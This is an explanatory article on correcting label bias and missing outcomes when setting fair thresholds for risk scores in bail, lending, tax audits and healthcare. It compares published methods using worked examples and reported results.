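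The cause may be how FairPUL estimates *c*. It averages the predicted chance of having a recorded arrest across people who have one. This is correct only if the model can identify positives almost with certainty. For group A in the ROC example, with complete records, this method would estimate *c* as 66% instead of 100%, and FairPUL would turn a 50% risk into a 76% risk.

The tests use the original recorded labels as the true labels, so for COMPAS they are still arrests. FairPUL allows the groups to have different base rates, but it assumes that the records are equally complete for both. It would therefore fail in the two-group example, where the records miss a quarter of B's positives and none of A's.

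### Repairs that assume the groups are alike

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) considers a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased against some groups. It assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, the first assumption means the groups have equal base rates. A person's true odds of being positive are then the recorded odds multiplied by a constant for that person's group. The effect is much like giving each group its own cut-off on recorded risk.

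The method finds the constants by trial and error. If the trained model flags too many people in one group, the next round of training gives more weight to that group's recorded negatives and less to its recorded positives. This repeats until the model satisfies the criterion. Criteria based on error rates depend on the true labels, which are unknown, so the method uses the recorded ones instead.

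Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method against true labels only on images of handwritten digits. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and set a target of 10% for the share of 2s in the method's predictions. Accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% for an uncorrected model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. The correction works when somebody supplies the right base rate, but a court has nobody to supply it. On five standard fairness datasets, they measured error and fairness against the recorded labels. On COMPAS, adjusting the outputs after training produced a smaller equal opportunity violation than reweighting (0.026 against 0.077) and fewer errors.

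Zhang and colleagues later compared several corrections on COMPAS. They recorded some of the disadvantaged group's negatives as positives in the training data, and judged the results against the original labels. Their own method trains a separate model on each group, uses both to look for suspicious labels, and drops those cases from training. The table shows the share of mistakes, with the gap in false positive rates in brackets, in percentage points:

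| Method | 20% mislabelled | 40% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 33% (19) | 32% (19) |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 37% (11) | 41% (4) |
| Wang and colleagues' peer loss | 39% (10) | 41% (8) |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 31% (14) | 30% (16) |

Zhang and colleagues say that their method consistently leaves the least unfairness. On COMPAS, it makes the fewest mistakes, but other methods leave smaller gaps between groups. The two methods with the smallest gaps get around two-fifths of cases wrong.

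Other methods change the labels themselves. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) trains a group of models and ranks the labels that the models most confidently reject, then flips those labels only where a flip brings the groups' base rates closer together. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) adds a graph that links each case to the ten most similar ones, strengthening links within tight clusters and weakening those between them. A label becomes more suspect if it differs from its neighbours' labels, especially across a strong link. The method combines this disagreement with the model's uncertainty and the effect of a flip on demographic parity.

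Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC and Fair-OBNC on a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, after adding errors to the training labels of one age group. They judged the results on clean labels. With 5% of labels wrong, the area under the ROC curve was 0.874 for GFLC and 0.813 for Fair-OBNC; with 20% wrong, the figures were 0.799 and 0.752. The comparison gives GFLC some advantage, because its result comes from one chosen configuration and Fair-OBNC's is an average over 50 random ones. More importantly, the researchers had first shuffled the age column, which made the true fraud rate the same in both age groups.

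In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham train a model on the majority group and use it to correct unfavourable labels in the minority group. In synthetic data with planted errors, 86.7% of the corrections were right, compared with 71.9% for a simpler method. They too generated the true labels without reference to group. On real datasets, they could check only that the groups' rates moved closer together, which the method is designed to achieve.

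None of these tests shows what happens when base rates really differ. In the ROC example, half of A and 30% of B were rearrested, and every label was correct. With the 5% tolerance that Sulaiman and Roy use, the rule they share with Fair-OBNC would relabel 80 of A's positives as negatives and 80 of B's negatives as positives. Fair-OBNC would start with B's highest-scoring negatives, who are the people the court wrongly flags. B's measured false positive rate would fall, although the court would still flag the same people.

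## How can thresholds be set when outcomes are missing for some people?

An analyst choosing cut-offs when outcomes are missing has to estimate how many unlabelled people in each group would have stayed out of trouble, and how many of those the court would flag. These estimates can't be made from the labelled cases alone. The table lists possible repairs, starting with those that rely on the strongest assumptions about past decisions.

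| Repair | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reweight the labelled cases | Past judges used nothing relevant outside the records, released some people of every kind, and the analyst can estimate each person's chance of release |
| Predict the missing outcomes | The same about past judges, and the predictions are right on average |
| Combine the two | The same about past judges, but only one of the two models has to be right |
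| Compare lenient and strict judges | Cases reach judges more or less at random, and a trend across judges continues to a judge who releases everyone |
| Label a random sample | Somebody can let people through, or investigate them, by lottery |

### Letting one released person stand for several

Kallus and Zhou give a formula that corrects the measured rate by weighting each labelled case. For one group, it is

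true FPR = (total weight of flagged labelled negatives) / (total weight of all labelled negatives)

The weight of a person with recorded characteristics *x* in group *a* is

P(*T* = 1 | *x*, *a*) / P(*Z* = 1 | *x*, *a*)

where, as before, *T* = 1 marks the population the rule will apply to and *Z* = 1 marks people with a label. If the rule will apply to every defendant, the numerator is 1 and the weight is one divided by the chance of having a label. Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number changes nothing, so only the relative chances within a group matter.

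In the earlier example, judges released all of B's low scorers and a third of its high scorers, and the measured false positive rate was 25% instead of 50%. Suppose they chose that third by lottery. Each of the 300 labelled negatives with a low score gets a weight of 1, and each of the 100 with a high score gets a weight of 3. The flagged negatives have a total weight of 300 out of 600, which gives the correct 50%. For a false positive rate of 20%, the analyst sets the cut-off so that 20% of the total weight of the group's labelled negatives lies above it.

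Kallus and Zhou tested reweighting in their loan simulation. The unweighted method gave the disadvantaged group a stricter cut-off than the full data would have, whatever cut-off the advantaged group had. Reweighting removed this extra strictness.

A lender that keeps its refused applications can estimate the chance of approval with an ordinary logistic regression. The police have no records of the people they didn't stop, so an analyst needs separate data on the population. The stop-and-frisk study therefore had to use census data and make strong assumptions about everything the census leaves out.

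Reweighting fails completely if judges never released a certain kind of person. If they had jailed all of B's high scorers, no labelled negative in B would be flagged, and the group's estimated false positive rate would be 0% whatever the weights. Reweighting therefore requires that judges released some people of every kind, a condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity. It is most likely to fail where a court followed a strict rule and jailed everyone above a cut-off, because the analyst needs those people's outcomes. Disagreement among judges helps, because a few judges may release the kind of defendant most would jail, which provides some labels.

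Very low chances of release also make the reweighted estimate unstable. In group A of the ROC example, judges released each defendant with a probability of one minus the risk. Only 2 of the 20 negatives with a 90% risk were released, so each gets a weight of 10. The reweighted false positive rate is the correct 16%, but it would be 19% if 4 of them had been released by chance instead of 2. Analysts often cap the weights to make the estimate more stable, but this introduces bias. A cap of 5 would lower the estimate from 16% to 14%.

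### Filling in the missing outcomes

An analyst can instead train a model on the people with labels and use it to predict everyone else's outcome. Lenders call methods that bring refused applicants back into the data "reject inference". Suppose B has 600 high scorers. Judges jailed 400 and released 200, half of whom stayed out of trouble. Under the model, each jailed high scorer counts as half a negative. That adds 200 flagged negatives to the 100 with labels, so the estimated false positive rate is again 300 out of 600 negatives, or 50%.

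Splitting each missing person between the two outcomes matters because assigning only the more likely outcome removes false positives from the estimate. In group A of the ROC example, everyone above the 70% cut-off is more likely than not to be rearrested, so the filled-in data would contain no new false positives. The estimated rate would be 4% or 5%, depending on which outcome is assigned to people with a risk of exactly 50%. The true rate is 16%, and ignoring the missing people gives 6%.

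Coston and colleagues fill in outcomes in this way to search for fairer models. They fix how much accuracy may be lost, perhaps 1% compared with the score a bank already uses, and look for the model with the smallest gap between groups. Most fairness methods instead fix the permitted gap and maximise accuracy. A bank may find it easier to choose a tolerable default rate than an acceptable gap. One of their measures of the gap is the difference between the groups' average scores among negatives, calculated over everyone, including people without a label. They report that predicting the missing outcomes can produce smaller gaps than reweighting.

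The search needs only the existing model's average loss, not its individual predictions, which is useful for auditing a commercial tool. In an audit using this search, COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model of similar accuracy in the class searched. A fairer score found this way still needs a cut-off, and groups whose negatives have equal average scores can still have different false positive rates at that cut-off.

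Valdrighi and colleagues describe a less obvious danger in filling in outcomes. The error in the measured gap depends on how many people in each group the lender refuses and how wrong the model is about them. Because the lender controls who is refused, an algorithm designed to shrink the measured gap can do so by changing refusals until the two groups' errors cancel out, without changing the true gap.

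One proposed algorithm keeps approving some doubtful applicants, so that the prediction model continues to receive data on people like those it refuses. It also penalises decision rules that make accepted and refused applicants too different. The test used a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, where a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. The lender starts with 1,000 units of money. The gap below is the difference between groups in the true rate at which the lender refuses creditworthy applicants.

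| Lender's method | Gap (percentage points) | Lender's money |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 38 | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods using accepted applicants only | 30 to 41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that knows every true label | 5 | 1,157 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues' method | 3 | 1,246 |
| The same, refusing the least promising applicants outright | 5 | 1,326 |

The three methods that used only accepted applicants barely reduced the gap across all applicants, because the gap among accepted applicants is zero by definition. The lender made much less money under the methods that worked. The result in the last row is encouraging for real lenders, since few would give every applicant some chance of a loan. But it comes from a market with ten credit scores and simple rules, and an algorithm that learns by lending is harder to justify when mistakes are costly.

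Neither reweighting nor prediction can correct for information that judges had but the file doesn't record. Suppose 70% of B's jailed high scorers would have reoffended, compared with 50% of those released, because judges noticed warning signs at the hearing. Then only 120 of the 400 jailed would have been negatives. The true false positive rate would be 220 out of 520, or 42%, but both methods would still estimate it at 50%, and an analyst would set B's cut-off too high.

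### Two chances to be right

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, combine prediction and reweighting, and extend Hardt and colleagues' adjustment to outcomes that depend on the decision. Their outcome is the potential outcome *Y*⁰, meaning what would happen if nobody intervened (for a defendant, after release). The counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among people with *Y*⁰ = 0:

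P(flag = 1 | *Y*⁰ = 0, group = *a*)

Counterfactual equalised odds requires this rate, and the matching true positive rate, to be equal across groups.

The distinction also matters when every case has a recorded outcome. One example is a school district that gives tutors to pupils who seem likely to fail. If a tutor saves a pupil from failing, the pupil is recorded as passing and becomes a hidden positive. Suppose 40% of minority pupils and 20% of majority pupils would fail without a tutor, and that 60% of those minority pupils and 40% of those majority pupils already have one. A tool satisfies equalised odds on the recorded results by flagging 80% of the pupils who fail and 10% of those who pass in each group. If tutoring always works, the tool flags only 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor, compared with 52% of the majority pupils who do.

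The false positive rates stay equal in this example only because it assumes the tool can't distinguish pupils who passed because of a tutor from those who would have passed without one. A better tool would flag many of the pupils who needed the tutor. The measured false positive rate would then be too high in both groups, and probably by more for the minority, which has more such pupils among its passes.

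For a court, the method works like this:

1. Divide the past cases at random into two halves.
2. In one half, train a model of the outcome using only released defendants, and a second model of each defendant's chance of release.
3. In the other half, give every defendant the risk that the outcome model predicts. For each released defendant, compare this with what happened, divide the difference by the chance of release, and add it to the predicted risk.
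4. For each group, add up one minus the corrected risk over the flagged defendants, and divide by the same sum over all defendants. The result is the false positive rate.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average.
6. Use the estimated rates in Hardt and colleagues' linear program for yes-or-no flags, allowing gaps between the groups up to a chosen limit.

The corrected risk of a released defendant is *m* + (*Y* − *m*) / *e*, where *m* is the predicted risk, *e* the chance of release and *Y* the recorded outcome. For a detained defendant, it is *m*. An individual's corrected risk can be negative or above 1, but this does no harm because only the totals matter.

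Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust. The earlier example of B's 600 high scorers shows why. They have a true risk of 50% and a one-in-three chance of release, and we assume that both models are right about the low scorers. The true false positive rate is 50%.

| Method | Predicted risk of high scorers | Assumed chance of release | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 70% (wrong) | Not used | 37.5% |
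| Reweighting alone | Not used | 1/2 (wrong) | 40% |
| Combined | 70% (wrong) | 1/3 | 50% |
| Combined | 50% | 1/2 (wrong) | 50% |
| Combined | 70% (wrong) | 1/2 (wrong) | 46% |

In the third row, the model predicts 80 too many reoffenders among the 400 jailed high scorers. It also predicts too many among the 200 released ones, and this error can be measured because their outcomes are recorded. Weighting the measured error by three cancels the overstatement for both groups.

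Both models are always slightly wrong, and the error that remains depends on the product of their errors. Mishler and colleagues prove that the adjusted rule's excess unfairness, and its extra loss compared with the best possible adjustment, shrink as fast as these estimates improve. If each model's error halves when the dataset becomes 16 times larger, which is slow, the product falls to a quarter, as ordinary sampling error would. The method can therefore use flexible machine learning models that learn slowly, whereas with prediction alone the fairness gap would shrink only as slowly as the model's error. In simulations with between 100 and 20,000 cases, the combined method improved at the expected rate and prediction alone did not.

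The guarantees still require overlap, and they require that released and detained defendants with the same records and flag would have behaved alike. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but not against errors that arise when a judge knew something that the file leaves out.

Mishler and colleagues demonstrated the method on 5,278 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data. The file doesn't record who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest. They allowed a gap of up to five percentage points in each rate and tested the result on the half of the data they had not used for fitting:

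| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before | 43% | 24% |
| False positive rate after | 39% | 42% |
| False negative rate before | 30% | 53% |
| False negative rate after | 36% | 41% |

The paper's figures for the gaps seem to have the two kinds of error swapped, so these are the rates for each group. The adjustment randomly removed 9% of Black defendants' flags and flagged 23% of unflagged white defendants. The share of wrong classifications rose from 36% to 39%. The adjustment equalised false positive rates mostly by wrongly flagging more white defendants, a consequence of equalising both error rates from a yes-or-no flag.

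The rates before adjustment are very close to ProPublica's original 45% and 23%, so correcting for detention seems to have changed little. I wouldn't read much into that, because the only characteristics available were sex, age, number of prior crimes and seriousness of the charge, and a judge sees far more. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and avoid drawing firm conclusions about COMPAS.

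Their second test used over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether another call about the family comes within six months if they don't investigate. For about a fifth of the calls, the estimated chance of an investigation was above 99%. The researchers removed these calls, which is a sensible response to poor overlap, since nobody needs a risk score for a case that staff will investigate anyway. As a result, any claim about equal error rates doesn't cover those families.

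The new tool they built for this test already had similar false positive rates for Black and white families, about two points apart. When they required a gap of at most one point and treated a false positive as more than one and a half times as bad as a false negative, the adjusted tool flagged almost nobody. When they treated a false negative as more than twice as bad as a false positive, it flagged everybody. Both rules treat the groups equally, but they are useless because they barely distinguish one family from another. This happens because the adjustment uses only the group and a yes-or-no flag, which leaves few possible rules to choose from.

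For predictive equality, an analyst who has the underlying score can avoid most of this. Steps 1 to 5 work for any cut-off, so the analyst can estimate each group's corrected false positive rate at every score and choose a pair of cut-offs at which the rates match. The analyst needs to randomise decisions only if the score is too coarse for an exact match.

### Learning from the most lenient judges

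The New York bail study described earlier extrapolates from lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. If cases are assigned to judges at random, this judge's defendants would include people whom other judges would have jailed for reasons that aren't in any file. Many of the city's judges release a large share of defendants, and some release 85% or more. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), the journal version of their work on algorithms for these courts, uses the same method to remove a racial gap in risk scores.

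An invented example shows how this would give a false positive rate. For each judge, we calculate what share of the released defendants in one racial group were harmless, and what share were both harmless and flagged.

| Judge's release rate | Harmless | Harmless and flagged | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 5% | 7% |
| 85% | 72% | 8% | 11% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 69% | 11% | 16% |

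Both shares change by three points for every 15 points of leniency, and extending the lines to 100% leniency gives 11 out of 69, or 16%. The analyst can repeat this at each cut-off for each group.

The city assigns judges by a rota, so which judge hears a case is close to random within a given courtroom, shift, weekday and month. Arnold and colleagues checked that defendants' characteristics did not predict whether they got a lenient judge. They also have to assume that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Their data cover 567,687 cases and 265 judges from 2008 to 2013.

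They first built a conventional algorithm, a linear regression on 12 characteristics such as age, charges and prior convictions, trained on released defendants. It scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would misbehave if released. The gap arises because Black defendants are more likely to have, for example, a prior felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way. The total gap is the sum of such differences across all 12 characteristics, each multiplied by the weight the algorithm gives that characteristic.

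Correcting for the missing outcomes and removing the racial gap were almost separate tasks. The correction alone cut mean squared error by about 12.5% but left the gap at 2.7 points. Removing the gap as well reduced the improvement only slightly, to the 12.1% mentioned earlier. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", though the correction alone would have produced the gain in accuracy.

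They compare three ways of removing the gap. Pre-processing estimates how much each characteristic, such as prior felony convictions, differs between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. It then subtracts that difference from every Black defendant's value and trains the algorithm on the results. Post-processing trains the algorithm first and then subtracts the average gap, about 2.7 points, from every Black defendant's score. In-processing requires the gap to be zero during training.

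Post-processing here is equivalent to adjusting thresholds, because subtracting 2.7 points from one group's scores and using a single cut-off gives the same decisions as raising that group's cut-off by 2.7 points. In a linear model, pre-processing also shifts every Black defendant's score by a constant, and differs only because the algorithm then fits new weights. For example, it put more weight on prior misdemeanour convictions and less on past missed court dates. It is therefore unsurprising that all three methods were about equally accurate.

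Arnold and colleagues prefer pre-processing because it needs only simple regressions and any linear algorithm built on the adjusted characteristics will have no gap. But post-processing also works for non-linear models, and in-processing in principle gives the most accurate predictions.

None of the three guarantees equal false positive rates, because each removes a difference in scores averaged over both people who would misbehave and people who would not. A court that wants predictive equality would still have to compare how often each group's members who would not misbehave are flagged. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no recommendations at the city's usual detention rate, the conventional algorithm recommended release about 5% less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential. The pre-processed algorithm left relatively small differences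 across a range of cut-offs.

The extrapolation is the weak point. The 2.7-point gap comes from a flexible curve fitted to the judges' data. A straight line gives 2.1 points and a quadratic curve gives 4.2. Nobody can tell which is right, because there is no data on a judge who releases everyone. A court whose most lenient judges release only half of defendants would have to extrapolate much further.

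In New York, the choice may not matter much for fairness. When Arnold and colleagues ignored the missing outcomes and removed the gap using released defendants alone, a gap of only 0.2 to 0.4 points remained in the whole population. This fits their earlier finding that selective labels added little bias in these courts, and is what one would hope for when nearly three-quarters of defendants are released. The result may not hold for a lender that refuses two-thirds of its applicants.

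### Labelling people at random

All these methods try to estimate what a random sample would have shown, and sometimes an institution can collect one. Imagine that the 600 high scorers in B are loan applicants, of whom the lender approved 200 and refused 400. If it approves 40 of the refused applicants by lottery and 20 repay, each of those 20 represents ten refused applicants who would have repaid. The estimated false positive rate is (100 + 200) out of (400 + 200), or 50%, accurate to within about five points. The lender doesn't need to know why loan officers refused anyone, because a lottery can't depend on their private information. But it must accept 20 defaults. In a bail court, the same design would release 40 people whom judges wanted to detain, which is probably why courts rely on chance variation in judge assignment instead.

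Tax authorities can do this more easily, because an audit reveals the outcome without letting anybody go. The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits by predicted risk, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of taxpayers line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. The sample is stratified, meaning that some kinds of taxpayer were more likely to be selected than others. The IRS set those probabilities, so the weights that correct for them are known rather than estimated.

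Black and colleagues trained a model to predict which taxpayers had understated the tax due by more than $200. Those taxpayers are the positives, and a false positive is an audit of anyone else. The researchers tried to equalise both error rates across ten income bands of equal size, once during training and once afterwards with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment. The IRS can audit only about 0.644% of taxpayers, so the researchers ranked everyone by the model's output and selected the top 0.644%.

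Neither method equalised the false positive rates among the people it selected:

| Method | Share of compliant taxpayers audited, by income band |
|---|---|
| No fairness step | 0.4% in the fifth band, none in the other nine |
| Equalised odds during training | From 0.3% to 1.8% |
| Hardt and colleagues' adjustment | 2.2% in the top band, none in the other nine |

(The paper's text says that the last method moved audits towards lower incomes, but its table of error rates shows the opposite.)

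Good labels could not help here because the researchers equalised false positive rates for the wrong decision. Both methods adjusted the model's prediction of who had misreported, which covers a large share of taxpayers, while the IRS acts only on the top of the ranking. The method used during training worked as intended across all predictions in the training data, where false positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 1.3%. But nothing kept those rates balanced once the budget limited audits to the most confident predictions. An analyst who wants equal false positive rates among audited taxpayers has to set each band's cut-off at the level where audits will happen.

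Even then, the estimates would be rough, because a random sample large enough to train a good model can still be too small to compare rare mistakes. The researchers kept a quarter of the sample for testing, about 18,000 tax returns across ten bands. At a false positive rate of half a percent, a band with 1,000 compliant taxpayers in the test data would contain about five false positives, so one more or fewer would change the rate by a fifth.

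Enforcing equalised odds during training also cut annual audit revenue from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion and raised the share of audits that found nothing from 3.5% to 13.6%. Predicting how much tax each person had failed to report, instead of whether they had under-reported at all, raised annual revenue to about $10.2 billion, although 20% to 23% of those audits found nothing. It also moved audits towards richer taxpayers without a fairness constraint.

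Random selection removes the bias in who has a label, but the label can still be wrong. Black and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even these line-by-line audits miss some evasion by high-income taxpayers. Some high-income taxpayers recorded as compliant are therefore evaders, and weighting the sample cannot reveal them.

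## When should the labels be fixed before the thresholds are adjusted?

An analyst who doubts the labels can adjust the thresholds now, adjust them using one of the corrections already described, or get better labels first. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the labels.

| Check, in order | Finding | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the recorded outcome the one the decision is about? | No | Fix the labels first |
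| 2. Which way do its errors run? | Only true negatives recorded as positives, regardless of score | Adjust now |
| 3. Do the errors depend on the score? | Hidden positives, unrelated to the score, in roughly known numbers | Adjust with a correction |
| 3. (continued) | Hidden positives with unusual or unknown scores | Audit a sample from each score band first |
| 4. Do the errors differ by group? | Too few in any group to create a gap that matters | Adjust now |
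| 5. Are outcomes missing? | Past judges released some people of every kind, for recorded reasons | Adjust with a correction |
| 5. (continued) | Past judges never released some kinds of people, or relied on unrecorded information | Collect labels first, or use differences between judges |
| 6. What would true labels cost? | Less than the likely harm from a wrong cut-off | Fix the labels first |
| 6. (continued) | More than that, or nobody can get them | Adjust provisionally if the direction is clear; otherwise leave the cut-offs alone or stop using the score |

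A later row can override an "adjust now" in an earlier row. The choice of outcome comes first because estimating how often the records miss an outcome is pointless if nobody should be predicting it. Cost comes last because it matters only if the labels have failed an earlier check.

### When the record measures the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that help patients with complex needs, for example by giving them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They often use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

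The programme is for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost next year. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost is appealing because it is in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably due to barriers to getting care and worse treatment when they get it. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin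 were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This problem was not visible in the cost data. Among the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. It also didn't use race. Doctors reviewed many of the cases but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and 18.3% would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

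Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model put in the top 3%:

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
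| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels seem reasonable, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, and kept the same predictors and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this reduction follows from the design, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. Still, the manufacturer used no fairness constraint and built the label from data it already had.

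### Why equal error rates on cost would not have helped

A flag in this setting brings help, so a mistake usually harms a sick patient who wasn't flagged. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them seriously ill. Of the ill patients, 160 in A have high costs but only 100 in B do, because ill people in B get less care. No healthy patients have high costs. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly flags those 160 people in A and 100 in B.

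The algorithm makes no mistakes in either group when cost is the label, so it satisfies predictive equality and equalised odds and the analyst has nothing to adjust. But it misses 20% of the ill patients in A and 50% in B.

Flagging more of B's ill patients would make the measured fairness worse. If the hospital found a way to flag another 60 of them, it would miss 20% of ill patients in each group. But all 60 would count as false positives in the cost records, so B's measured false positive rate would rise from 0% to 6.7%. An analyst enforcing predictive equality on cost would reverse the change.

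The formula for hidden positives can't correct the adjustment either. B's ill patients with low costs are hidden positives, and a model trained on cost gives them low scores, so the label errors are closely related to the score. The formula would put B's false positive rate at −12.5%. Labels that record the wrong outcome are therefore the clearest case for fixing the labels first.

A label records the wrong outcome if even complete, error-free records would not measure what the decision-maker wants to predict. Perfect cost records, for example, would still not measure health. Arrests would measure offending if police caught every offender and arrested nobody else, so for a court that wants to predict offending, arrests are the right outcome recorded with errors. For a court that cares only about violence, an arrest for any offence is the wrong outcome.

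### How to choose a better label

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) points out that no automatic test can reveal that a model was built to predict the wrong outcome. Somebody has to write down what the decision requires and compare it with what the model predicts. For instance, a clinic might want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments also include patients who had no way to get there.

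The playbook recommends ranking people by score and then comparing the groups' average need at each level. This requires some measure of need, and every measure has flaws. Even a count of chronic illnesses leaves out people who never see a doctor. The playbook therefore suggests trying several measures, such as diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

In one hospital's emergency department, the existing rule for who should be seen first relied partly on how many resources a patient was likely to use. Doctors and nurses instead listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers looked for those conditions in the health records. The rule caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. For this decision, missing a critical condition is worse than assessing someone who turns out to be fine, because a quick assessment uses few resources.

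A doctor's diagnosis can be a poor label too. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) predicted diabetes in a national American health survey of 18,000 people. A model trained on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Everyone in the survey had also taken a blood test, so the researchers could add the undiagnosed cases to the label.

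If only the poor label is available, leaving out some predictors may help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The person living there has probably committed fewer offences. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, that person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore use neighbourhood to raise that person's risk estimate when it should lower it.

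Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove that dropping a predictor from a model that is linear in it improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other predictors, its correlations with the true and recorded outcomes have opposite signs. On a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health data, they trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, and the other left out past costs and demographics, keeping the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

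Dropping a predictor is cheaper than relabelling, but the analyst has to know how the predictor relates to the true outcome. The researchers also tried this on 25,918 felony arrests, simulating the offences because nobody knows the real ones. Dropping neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about offending and hurt under others.

For bail, Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are usually all that a court can observe. They note that analysts often predict arrests for violent crime rather than for minor crime, because researchers believe these arrests are less biased. This brings the label closer to what worries a judge, but it doesn't remove the errors. In the national figures described earlier, police were less likely to make an arrest for a violent offence if the offender was Black.

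### When the outcome is right but the record has errors

The next thing to check is the direction of the errors, which may settle whether the labels need fixing first. Random wrongful arrests leave the measured false positive rate about right, but hidden positives distort it. An analyst who finds only random wrongful arrests can adjust the thresholds for predictive equality now, though the errors may still lead them to choose a poor common rate.

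When some positives are hidden, the analyst next needs to find out whether their scores are typical of positives. If they are, the number of hidden positives is enough to correct the estimated false positive rate. If they aren't, that correction can make the estimate worse, as it did in the example where the court had flagged only 10 of the 100 hidden positives. A small audit that samples people at each score level is safer.

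Group differences come next because they depend on this. Even if police miss the same share of offenders in both groups, the distortion can differ between them, because it also depends on the base rate and on how well the score works. The analyst can work out the smallest number of hidden positives that would create a gap that matters, and adjust the thresholds now if the true number is almost certainly far smaller.

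*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models the true outcome and the recording process together. This makes predictions more accurate and helps with fairness when the analyst has strong prior information about how the records go wrong. If that information is weak, the model shows how much the predictions depend on guesses, which can help the analyst decide whether a correction is worth attempting.

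Missing outcomes need a separate check, because the measured rates can be wrong even when every label in the file is correct. If past judges jailed everyone above some score, reweighting can't help. The court then has to collect outcomes for some people it would normally detain, or find cases decided by more lenient judges.

If a court using ProPublica's file cares about violence, it should first replace the label "any new arrest" with "arrest for a violent crime", which is easy because the file has both. The new label would still miss some offenders, perhaps more in one group and perhaps with unusual scores. An audit wouldn't uncover crimes that nobody reported, so the court would have only a range of possible false positive rates for each group. It would then have to decide whether to adjust the thresholds anyway.

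### The case for adjusting now

Better labels can take a long time, and people are wrongly flagged in the meantime. The emergency department needed a panel of clinicians to list the conditions, then doctors and data scientists to find them in the records. A court can change a cut-off much faster and change it back if it was wrong.

Perfect labels may also never exist. Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that wants to predict "employee quality", which nobody can measure directly. Because the true label will never be available, they recommend testing how much errors in the substitute label could change the result.

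This argument is strongest when the direction of the true gap is clear but its size is not. In Broward County, only an extreme pattern of unrecorded reoffending could make the false positive rates equal for Black and white defendants. A court that accepts predictive equality as a goal could therefore raise the cut-off for Black defendants part of the way now, and decide how much further to go once it has better data.

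### The case for fixing the labels first

The argument from urgency holds only if the adjustment reduces the harm. In the earlier example with 100 missing rearrests, equalising the recorded rates created a gap between the true rates, which had been equal. Acting quickly may therefore only cause harm sooner if the direction of the gap is unknown.

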